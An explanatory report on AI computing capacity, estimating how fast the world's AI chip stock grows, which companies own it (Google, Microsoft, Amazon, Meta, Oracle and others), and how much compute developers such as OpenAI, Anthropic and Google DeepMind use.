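Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated in 2011 that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew 58% a year between 1986 and 2007, doubling about every 18 months. They counted instructions per second on ordinary computers, so their series can't be joined to one measured in H100e.

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI compute since early 2025, ranging from 2.3× to 3.3× a year. They differ mostly because they measure different things over different periods.

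| Published | Growth per year | Doubling time | What grew | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2.3× | 10 months | Stock of Nvidia chips | From 2019 |
| January 2026 | 3.3× | 7 months | Quarterly additions | From 2022 |
| May 2026 | About 3× | 8 months | World stock | 2025 |
| October 2026 | 2.5× | 9 months | Quarterly additions | From 2024 |
| November 2026 | 2.6× | 9 months | World stock | Year to mid-2026 |

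The 2.3× figure covers only Nvidia and includes several years before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which set off a surge in demand.

The 3.3× figure is the easiest to misread because Epoch AI presented it as the growth of "total available computing capacity" but calculated it from the compute sold in each quarter. Epoch AI used a log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of quarterly sales to find a single growth rate for the whole period. The 90% interval is 2.7× to 4.1×.

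Growth varied too much in these years for a single rate to describe it well. Quarterly sales rose 5.9× between the fourth quarters of 2022 and 2023, from 91,000 to 534,000 H100e. Over the next year, the combined sales of Nvidia and Google rose only 2.9×.

Changes in coverage also push up the 3.3× growth rate. Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter the data in 2024, so their chips raise the later quarters but not the earlier ones. In Epoch AI's own table, these companies account for about 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI had considered the effect minimal on the grounds that they made less than 10% of AI chips at the start of that year. Even so, leaving all three out of a fit through September 2025 lowers the growth rate by only about a tenth, which is well within the interval.

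The October estimate avoids most of these problems by treating 2023 separately. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found that additions had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate at roughly 6× for 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers. The 2.5× rate is below January's interval, but the two don't conflict, because the January trend includes the 2023 surge.

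It isn't clear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report some evidence of a slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The data included no sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips, because Nvidia hadn't recorded any by the end of its July quarter.

All five rates come from the same institute, and the last four use the same database, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Company accounts provide a partial check. Hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing at about 70% a year, and according to Epoch AI, AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At those rates, the compute bought each year would grow about 2.2× annually (1.7 × 1.3). That is a little below 2.5×, but hyperscalers aren't the only buyers, and not all of their capital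 spending goes on chips.

The largest individual AI supercomputers and data centers have had doubling times similar to the world total's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that record keeps growing faster than the world total, the largest data center will hold a rising share of the world's AI compute.

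### How the stock follows additions

If additions grow at a constant rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. Suppose designers sell 100 units of compute this year and sales have always grown 2.5× a year. They sold 40 units last year, 16 the year before, 6.4 before that, and so on. The whole series adds up to about 167 units, so this year's sales make up 60% of the stock. In general:

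**Share of the stock under a year old = 1 − 1 ÷ (growth of the stock over the past year)**

This formula holds exactly for any growth history, as long as nobody retires chips. The stock grew 2.9× in 2025, so 66% of it was under a year old at the end of the year. By mid-2026, that share had fallen to 62%.

The surge of 2023 explains why the stock was growing faster than additions. After sales jump, the stock grows very quickly because it is small compared with the new sales, and its growth slows as chips accumulate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock roughly tripled in 2025, while the compute added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. The stock's growth has since fallen to 2.6×, close to the 2.5× for additions, as expected. A fall in the stock's growth rate is therefore not by itself evidence that chip sales are slowing.

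If sales had stopped growing in mid-2026 and stayed at 20 million H100e a year, the stock would still have grown from 33 million to 53 million H100e over the next year, a factor of 1.6.

### The capacity to run agents

An H100e measures arithmetic, but a chip running a trained model often spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights (the numbers set during training). The model takes up 500 gigabytes and runs on one Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

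The model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. For each token, the chips read all the weights from memory. The rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and reading them for a 1,000-token answer takes 868 milliseconds. One reading can serve many users at once, but retrieving the stored record of each user's conversation adds about half a millisecond.

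With 100 users, memory is therefore busy for about 920 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for the answers takes at most 50 milliseconds. Operators can use the arithmetic units' idle time to process the next users' questions, which takes 100 milliseconds if each question is 8,000 tokens long. The units are still idle for more than 80% of the time, so doubling their speed would barely help. They become the bottleneck only at around 870 simultaneous users.

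Real racks fall short of these speeds. Epoch AI calibrated the model against 111 benchmark runs and found that they achieved about 65% of the theoretical arithmetic speed and 30% of the memory speed. It then estimated that, at the end of 2025, the roughly 3.4 million Blackwell chips in 72-chip racks could produce 20 billion tokens per second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input. If each contained 128,000, they could produce only 500 million, a fortieth as many. Requests that long are typical of some agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps and keep rereading code, documents and their own earlier work.

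*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index to account for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6×.

The difference implies that the newest chips are much better at running agents per unit of compute. For every unit of compute in the mid-2025 stock, designers sold another 1.6 units over the following year. Those 1.6 units added 3.6 units of inference capacity, so each H100e sold that year could do the work of about 2.25 H100e of the older stock when running agents. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the world's total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1× a year, against 3.4× for computing capacity.

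Inference capacity can keep outgrowing compute by this much only if each new generation of chips provides more of it per H100e than the last. If the next year's chips were no better than these by that measure and the stock again grew 2.6×, the capacity to run agents would grow about 3.0×.

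## Google and the other large owners

Five American companies owned about 71% of the 20 million H100e that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Google was the largest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's fleet at around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Google's own TPUs made up almost 4 million of that (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), and Nvidia chips made up most of the rest.

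Google doesn't publish the size of its TPU fleet. But it buys the chips from Broadcom, which has to tell its shareholders how much it earns from AI chips.

### Estimating Google's TPUs from Broadcom's accounts

Broadcom had almost exactly $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. This includes networking chips, so Epoch AI counts only the custom AI chips, which Broadcom's executives put at about 65% of the total, or $13 billion. Epoch AI assumes that Google accounted for roughly 90% of that, or about $12 billion.

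The 90% is an estimate, but other evidence supports it. Broadcom earned $8–8.5 billion from custom AI chips in 2024, when its only big customers for them were Google and Meta. Meta disclosed that it had spent $987 million with Broadcom, so Google must have spent $7–7.5 billion. Google's total capital spending rose by about 75% in 2025. If its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it reached $12–13 billion.

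The next step needs a price per chip, which neither company publishes. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the logic die, the memory, the packaging, and the circuit board and assembly. It then allows for Broadcom's profit:

**Price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)**

Epoch AI thinks the margin is around 60%, with a plausible range of 50–65%. The bank UBS estimated 55%. In 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, firmly rejected a suggestion that the margin was only 45–50%.

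| TPU | Production cost | Median price to Google | Chips per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 370,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 167,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 244,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 83,000 |

The last step is to divide the $12 billion among the models. If, for illustration, Google spent half of it on the v6e and a quarter each on the v5p and v7, it would have received 1.46 million v6e chips, 500,000 v5p chips and 250,000 v7 chips, or 2.2 million in all. Epoch AI's own estimate is roughly 2 million chips a year in both 2024 and 2025.

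The v7's price matters most for recent quarters. The Information reported $12,000 and one analyst estimated $13,000, but a semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000. If $8,000 is right, the same spending bought 50% more v7s than it would have at $12,000.

The mix of TPU models is the weakest input. Google says little about it, so Epoch AI relies largely on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. In January 2026, those conversations persuaded Epoch AI that Google switches to each new generation faster than it had assumed. Epoch AI revised the mix and Broadcom's margins, which raised its estimate of the total computing power of TPUs by 36% but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%. The 36% increase was larger than the distance from the current central estimate to either end of its 90% interval, so the interval is probably too narrow.

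Google still appears to be the largest owner. Even if its TPU total were at the bottom of the interval, it would have about 4 million H100e including its Nvidia chips, compared with just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, the second-largest owner.

Google is far ahead in compute even though Microsoft had higher capital spending in 2025, at about $110 billion against $90 billion. Much of the reason is that Google pays less for its chips. At $12,000, a TPU v7 costs about $5,200 per H100e, while a B300 costs Nvidia's customers about $17,000 per H100e. Google pays Broadcom's margin on each TPU, but Nvidia's margin is higher and its chip costs more to make.

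### Who owns a TPU in 2026?

TPU production has since grown very fast. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the quarter before, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster. The quarter's shipments equalled about half of the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

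Tan said Broadcom had delivered the v7 "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google" that quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Until 2025, outsiders could only rent TPUs through Google's cloud. SemiAnalysis reported that Google was starting to sell whole TPU systems to several customers, with Anthropic and Meta among the big ones.

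Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders with Broadcom for v7s in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI interprets Broadcom's remarks as a plan to deliver 1 gigawatt of them in 2026, or roughly 600,000 chips. That would be 10–20% of the year's TPU production. It would also be about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle's entire fleet at the end of 2025. (At $12,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost only $7.2 billion, so the orders presumably include other equipment or later deliveries.)

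It is less clear whether Anthropic will own these chips. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* describes the 1 gigawatt as part of Anthropic's agreement with Google Cloud, which sounds more like renting. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to buy the chips directly, but it links the deal to a data center that Anthropic is developing with Fluidstack, and it describes that project's ownership as complicated. Counting all TPUs as Google's was safe through 2025, but doing so now could attribute more than a million H100e to the wrong owner.

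The revenue method is also getting harder to use. Broadcom has started shipping Jalapeno, OpenAI's first custom chip, so analysts have another customer's revenue to subtract. HSBC expected Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to fall to 78% in 2026. MediaTek is also working on a version of the eighth-generation TPU, whose shipments won't appear in Broadcom's accounts.

### Amazon: counting from the buildings

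There is no comparable revenue data for Amazon's Trainium chips, because Amazon owns the company that designs them and pays its outside design partners relatively little. A January 2026 estimate by You and colleagues therefore started from data centers. They used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that two campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, together had 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They judged this to be about half of all Trainium2s, so they estimated a total of 2 to 3 million.

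The "half" was based mostly on a judgment about the Trainium chips outside the two campuses. SemiAnalysis had estimated that Anthropic already had about 15% of its late-2025 Trainium capacity before the campuses opened, and Amazon also used the chips for its own services. But Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2s rose 150% in the quarter after the campuses started up, which suggested that the campuses held most of the chips available to cloud customers.

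In February 2026, Amazon announced that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2s. Epoch AI now thinks the campuses had only about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, because the Indiana site had about 714,000 instead of the million that Amazon had planned. If the total was 1.4 million, the campuses held about 74% of it. The original estimate counted too many chips at the campuses, which inflated it by about a quarter, and assumed that the campuses held too small a share of the total, which inflated it by another 40%.

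Better data on the buildings would not have fixed this. Epoch AI reran the method with the lower campus figures and explicit ranges for the shares, and got 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. A satellite count gives a decent minimum, but the number of chips beyond the visible sites is guesswork. Morgan Stanley did better by using TSMC's packaging capacity. It forecast 1.1 million Trainium2s for 2025, and adding about 300,000 from 2024 gives 1.4 million. That forecast had seemed too low to You and colleagues.

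In Amazon's disclosure, "landed" could mean delivered or running, and the number probably refers to early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI thinks these ambiguities might add an error of about 10%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates that the 1.4 million chips would need about 1.2 gigawatts of IT power.

Their computing power comes to a little over 0.9 million H100e. Estimates of Amazon's older chips from 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million, but each is about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2, so even a million would add only 0.2 million H100e. The count leaves out Trainium3, which Amazon released in December 2025.

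### Dividing Nvidia's chips among buyers

Because many of Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, Epoch AI combines three kinds of evidence to work out who ends up with them.

For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% of its data center revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. That figure excludes Meta, which doesn't run a public cloud. The five companies together probably accounted for close to 60% of the revenue.

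Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google 5.6%. Data centers made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, which puts Microsoft's share of data center revenue at around 21%. Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, more than twice Meta's 224,000.

Those estimates stop at the beginning of 2025, so Epoch AI used capital spending to extend them. If Meta had continued to provide 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate for Meta to 13%. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta but put most of it into computing equipment, because it leases its buildings, so Epoch AI estimated its share at 7–8%. Epoch AI left Microsoft at 21%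 and raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each.

Converting revenue into chips also requires an adjustment for price. Hyperscalers pay 5–10% less than neoclouds, according to SemiAnalysis. Because they make up half the market, their discount lowers the average price, so each dollar they spend buys only 3–6% more chips than average. Nvidia sold about 2.5 million H100e in the quarter to October 2025, so with this adjustment Microsoft, at 21% of revenue, would have bought about 550,000.

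There are some useful checks on these shares:

- **Meta:** It said in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 Hoppers that year. If it did, it bought about 12.5% of them, slightly above the analysts' 11%.
- **Oracle:** Its share implies that it bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. The Stargate site in Abilene had about half of that installed by September, which is reasonable for its biggest project.
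- **Microsoft:** A direct estimate from its capital spending gives 18% of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue. The same approach gives Meta 11%.

The last check suggests that Epoch AI's shares for the two companies could be a few percentage points too high. The split between Amazon and Google is also uncertain, because both have their own chips and could have cut back on Nvidia chips without any obvious change in their total spending.

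For AMD, Epoch AI relies on Omdia's estimate that Meta bought about half of the MI300X chips sold in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. It treats both shares as high-end estimates, but AMD sells too few chips for any overestimate to change the ranking.

### The result

longform.social lists Epoch AI's April 2026 estimates for the five hyperscalers. The other rows below come from Epoch AI's separate estimates, except the last, which is what remains of the 20 million H100e.

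| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% |
| **Five hyperscalers** | **14.2 million** | **71% (63% in early 2024)** |
| Chinese companies, official purchases only | 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 million | 3% |
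| Everyone else | 3.3 million | 17% |

The article on longform.social says that AMD supplies about half of Amazon's fleet, but "AMD" is almost certainly a mistake for "Nvidia". Epoch AI knows of no major purchases of AMD's AI chips by Amazon.

The figures for the hyperscalers' combined share come from Epoch AI. Its earlier published estimate was several points lower, with the five companies' share rising from about 60% to about two-thirds, but the increase is similar in both versions. Part of the increase may come from better coverage, because the early-2024 figure leaves out some of Google's and Amazon's older chips.

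The count omits Meta's own chips, of which it has deployed hundreds of thousands, but Epoch AI notes that Meta's and Microsoft's chip programs are far smaller than Google's and Amazon's.

The order of Microsoft and Meta may be more certain than their overlapping intervals suggest. Much of the uncertainty about the size of their fleets comes from the total number of chips Nvidia has sold, and a higher total would raise both estimates. Their order depends on each company's share of those chips, which analysts know somewhat better.

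The ranking measures ownership, not use, and Meta's AI lab, like Google's, gets only part of its parent's fleet.

### SpaceX, CoreWeave and the rest

xAI, which became part of SpaceX in 2026, is unusual among AI developers because it has owned most of the compute it uses. Epoch AI doesn't estimate its share of Nvidia's revenue. It adds up the operating capacity of xAI's two big data centers near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which was about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. This mostly misses chips that SpaceX had received but not yet switched on, so the figure is somewhat low compared with the hyperscalers'. Outside investors also own part of Colossus 2. SpaceX has since started renting capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google.

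CoreWeave is the easiest large owner to measure, because it publishes its power capacity and has sometimes published its number of chips. In 2024, it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip, which matches the power needed by an H100 and its share of the server and network. In 2025, it disclosed only its power capacity, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave added about 247,000 chips that year, assuming that it bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and that each B200 or B300 needed 2,100–2,300 watts.

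Including those waiting to be installed, CoreWeave had an estimated 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, or 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI checked the model by multiplying the number of running chips by typical rental prices, assuming that customers rented the chips 80% of the time. This gave revenue of $4.9 billion for 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

The remaining 3.3 million H100e are harder to assign. Epoch AI thinks other neoclouds, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, may own most of the Nvidia chips in this group. But CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. If that is true of chip holdings, those 15 companies together own less than 0.85 million H100e, or about a quarter of the remainder. The rest would have to belong to Asian and Middle Eastern clouds, to many very small ones, or to companies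 that aren't cloud providers.

Known owners of the remainder include Tesla, which said it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, and US national laboratories, which have large scientific machines. "Sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the US support, accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, or more than a third of the revenue that didn't come from the five hyperscalers. But private companies seem to own most of these projects, and many of those companies are neoclouds, so the sovereign and neocloud categories overlap. The remainder probably also includes chips smuggled into China.

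Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no comprehensive breakdown of this group. The unidentified owners together have about as much compute as Microsoft, but the largest of them could have 50,000 H100e or 500,000. This gap matters more than the uncertainty about Microsoft or Meta when trying to work out who could assemble a large cluster.

### Is concentration peaking?

Nvidia's sales have started to shift away from the hyperscalers. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia reported that the hyperscalers, this time including Meta, made up slightly over 50% of its data center revenue. Epoch AI put the five companies' share at 53%, down from nearly 60% earlier in 2025. Nvidia said its other customers had led the quarter's growth.

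Later figures are harder to interpret. In August, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (Estrada, 2026) reported an even split between hyperscalers and other customers. For the quarter to October, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from everyone else, a hyperscale share of 56%. Sales to the others had grown 195% in a year, which implies that the hyperscale share was 69% a year earlier.

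That 69% doesn't fit well with the "slightly over 50%" that Nvidia gave one quarter later. The new category probably includes more companies than Epoch AI's five. The decline over the year is still large, but the five hyperscalers' exact share in late 2026 is uncertain.

Nvidia's revenue also leaves out the TPUs and Trainiums that keep adding to Google's and Amazon's fleets. As a rough estimate, Nvidia's October quarter represents about 4.9 million H100e at $17,000 each, and the hyperscalers' 56% share of that is 2.7 million. Broadcom's TPUs add 2 million, of which Google might have kept 85%, or 1.7 million. The hyperscalers would then have received about 64% of the new compute from these two sellers, compared with 71% of the existing stock. If they still owned 71% of the 33 million H100e in mid-2026, one such quarter would lower their share to about 70%.

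Concentration has probably peaked, but the evidence so far suggests it is falling slowly. The calculation leaves out Trainium, AMD and Chinese chips, which could change the result, as could the price of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

Anthropic's orders could speed up the decline. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* reports plans for 5 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic in 2027 and another 10 in 2028. At the v7's efficiency, 5 gigawatts of IT power would be almost 7 million H100e, more than Google's fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic would join the largest owners within two years if it owned the chips, but it could barely appear in the table if Google or a group of investors owned them and rented them to Anthropic.

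Nvidia wants more buyers, and it invests in neoclouds partly to stop a few hyperscalers from dominating the market. But hyperscalers are some of the neoclouds' best customers. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and re-rents them to its own customers, and Meta has signed a large deal with CoreWeave. Hyperscalers can therefore own a smaller share of the chips while still controlling much of what the chips are used for.

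## OpenAI and Anthropic: developers that rent their compute

OpenAI probably used more AI compute than any other developer at the end of 2025, but neither it nor Anthropic appears in the table of owners, because cloud companies own almost all the chips the two developers use. OpenAI's compute is mostly counted under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's under Amazon and Google.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) measures accessible compute instead. It includes only chips that are already running, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the ownership figures.

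### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting these figures into H100e depends on which chips OpenAI used. Epoch AI assumes that they were all Nvidia chips and that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales outside China about one quarter earlier. OpenAI mostly signs multi-year contracts, so older chips stay in the fleet.

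The table shows how much the mix matters. Its power figures include each chip's share of the other IT equipment.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 930 W | 0.32 | 350 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,450 W | 1 | 690 |
| B200 in a 72-chip rack | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| B300 in a 72-chip rack | 2,220 W | 2.53 | 1,140 |

Epoch AI's assumptions imply that OpenAI had about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell by the end of 2025. If all the Blackwells are B200s, 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell together draw 4,240 watts and provide 4.01 H100e, or about 945 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, 1,900 megawatts would support about 660,000 Hoppers and 450,000 Blackwells, with the computing power of 1.8 million H100s. The full model also includes some A100s, which lower the average computing power per megawatt. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with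 a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

OpenAI's fleet would have had 1.3 million H100e if it were all Hoppers and 2.3 million if it were all B200s. Neither is realistic, because Nvidia was selling mostly Blackwells by late 2025, but OpenAI already had 0.6 gigawatts before Blackwells arrived in large numbers.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI was reporting IT power or the power of whole facilities. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that it was IT power. If OpenAI meant facility power, the estimate could fall to just over 1 million H100e.

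Rounding hardly affects the 2025 figure, but it makes the earlier ones imprecise. A reported 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so OpenAI's power capacity could have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 4.3 in 2024.

### Checking the estimate against OpenAI's cloud bill

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew at a steady rate, it had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. That would be enough to rent 1.4 million H100e at $2.00 an hour or 1.9 million at $1.50. Epoch AI estimates 1.64 million H100e using a similar calculation, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

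This is close to the power-based estimate, but the two aren't entirely independent. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI meant IT power partly because the result agreed better with the spending. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

Nvidia has provided weaker support. It told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" had generated a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100e would be about 13% of the 13 million that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

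The estimate probably excludes chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks including them could raise the estimate by up to about 25%. OpenAI can't move those chips to research, and since a renegotiation in April 2026 it no longer receives a share of the revenue from them, so there is little reason to count them as OpenAI's.

### Anthropic: a rival's estimate

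The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI is a competitor, so it isn't an ideal source, and Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Anthropic mainly uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2s used about 52% of Anthropic's power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the other chips averaged 977. The combined average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic (interval 0.84 to 1.72 million). This estimate depends less on the chip mix than OpenAI's does. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers it by only 15%.

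Anthropic's cloud bill suggests a lower number. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. If its spending grew steadily from the $2.5 billion it spent in 2024, it would have reached about $10.7 billion a year by the end of 2025. That would cover 1.19 million H100e only if Anthropic paid about $1.03 an hour for each. At the $1.70 an hour implied by Epoch AI's spending-based estimate for OpenAI, it would cover 720,000.

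Such a low total is hard to believe because Amazon's two campuses for Anthropic alone had about 670,000 H100e, which would leave almost nothing for the chips Anthropic rents elsewhere. Anthropic may have paid less because Trainiums and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips, or its spending may have risen sharply late in the year. A total above 1 million seems likely, but the second digit of "1.2 million" is unreliable.

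### Research and inference

A developer can use the same rented chips for research and training or for serving customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between the two, according to Epoch AI, leaving the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100s for research and training. In 2024, research and training took a larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models.

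Anthropic appears to put more of its compute into research than into serving customers. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) takes these figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

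Those two figures add up to $12.1 billion, but *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts spending in the second quarter at $5.6 billion. Anthropic would then have had to spend $6.5 billion in the first quarter, before its big expansion, which seems unlikely. The $9.7 billion may therefore already include inference, in which case research's share was about 75% instead of 80%.

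### Five developers compared

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for the five American developers that it believes have the most compute. SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI.

| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
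| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The interval for SpaceXAI is narrow because almost all of its compute was in two data centers, and its parent company has described their chips to investors. A later run of the model, which allows for the chance that part of an expansion was already running in December, gives 635,000.

Google DeepMind's interval is so wide that the lab could have had well over OpenAI's total or not much more than half of it. To estimate its compute, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69% were running, or 3.4 million. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. The rest of the calculation depends on how much of each half was for DeepMind:

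**DeepMind's share = (cloud half × DeepMind's share of it) + (internal half × DeepMind's share of it)**

The cloud half includes chips that Google rents to outsiders, such as Anthropic, and chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of this half (range 20–61%). The internal half covers DeepMind's research and consumer products as well as advertising, search and maps, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 57% of it (range 40–81%). These guesses imply that DeepMind accounted for about 46% of Google's running compute.

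The outside evidence is inconsistent. SemiAnalysis estimated that training for DeepMind took about 40% of all Google's compute. That would be 80% of the half Google uses internally, leaving only a tenth of the total for consumer chatbots, advertising and everything else. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports a $16.8 billion expense category that it says is mostly shared AI research. That's nearly as much as the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, but it includes salaries and some costs unrelated to AI.

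At Meta, the competing use is recommender systems, the models that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. They support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to give them a lot of compute. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that recommender systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI lab had about half (range 33–80%) of the company's 1.7 million running H100e, and adds a small amount for rented chips.

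Meta said most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes recommenders. But that spending also covers things unrelated to AI, so the statement doesn't show how Meta divided its AI chips.

### Who uses the rest?

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the roughly 16 million running at the end of 2025, assuming a one-quarter deployment lag. With a two-quarter lag, their share would be about 47%, because the world total would fall proportionally more than theirs. Epoch AI similarly concluded in May that the five developers probably used less than half.

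Google and Meta account for some of the remaining 10 million H100e. About 1.8 million of Google's running H100e weren't for DeepMind, though Anthropic was renting some of those. Meta had about 0.8 million outside its AI lab. Microsoft might have been using another 0.4 million to host OpenAI's models.

Most of the rest is unexplained. Epoch AI's list of likely users includes smaller language model developers, companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and groups working on images, audio, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also develop large models, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute they use for this. Chinese developers are also likely users.

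### Anthropic rents Colossus 1

Anthropic had planned to grow tenfold in 2026, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate. This left the company severely short of compute, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), and customers had been complaining about usage limits.

In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's xAI had built to train its own models. The site had over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and xAI said Anthropic would use them to raise capacity for Claude subscribers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site has 276,000 H100e of compute and 340 megawatts of IT power, with a capital cost of $12.9 billion.

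Within about a month, Anthropic gained almost a quarter as much compute as it had used at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI lost the use of the same amount. A table of compute owners would not change. Building a comparable data center would have taken much longer.

The agreement also covered part of the newer Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, and either party could leave with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total for the full term, but because of the exit clause, neither side had firmly committed to anything like that amount.

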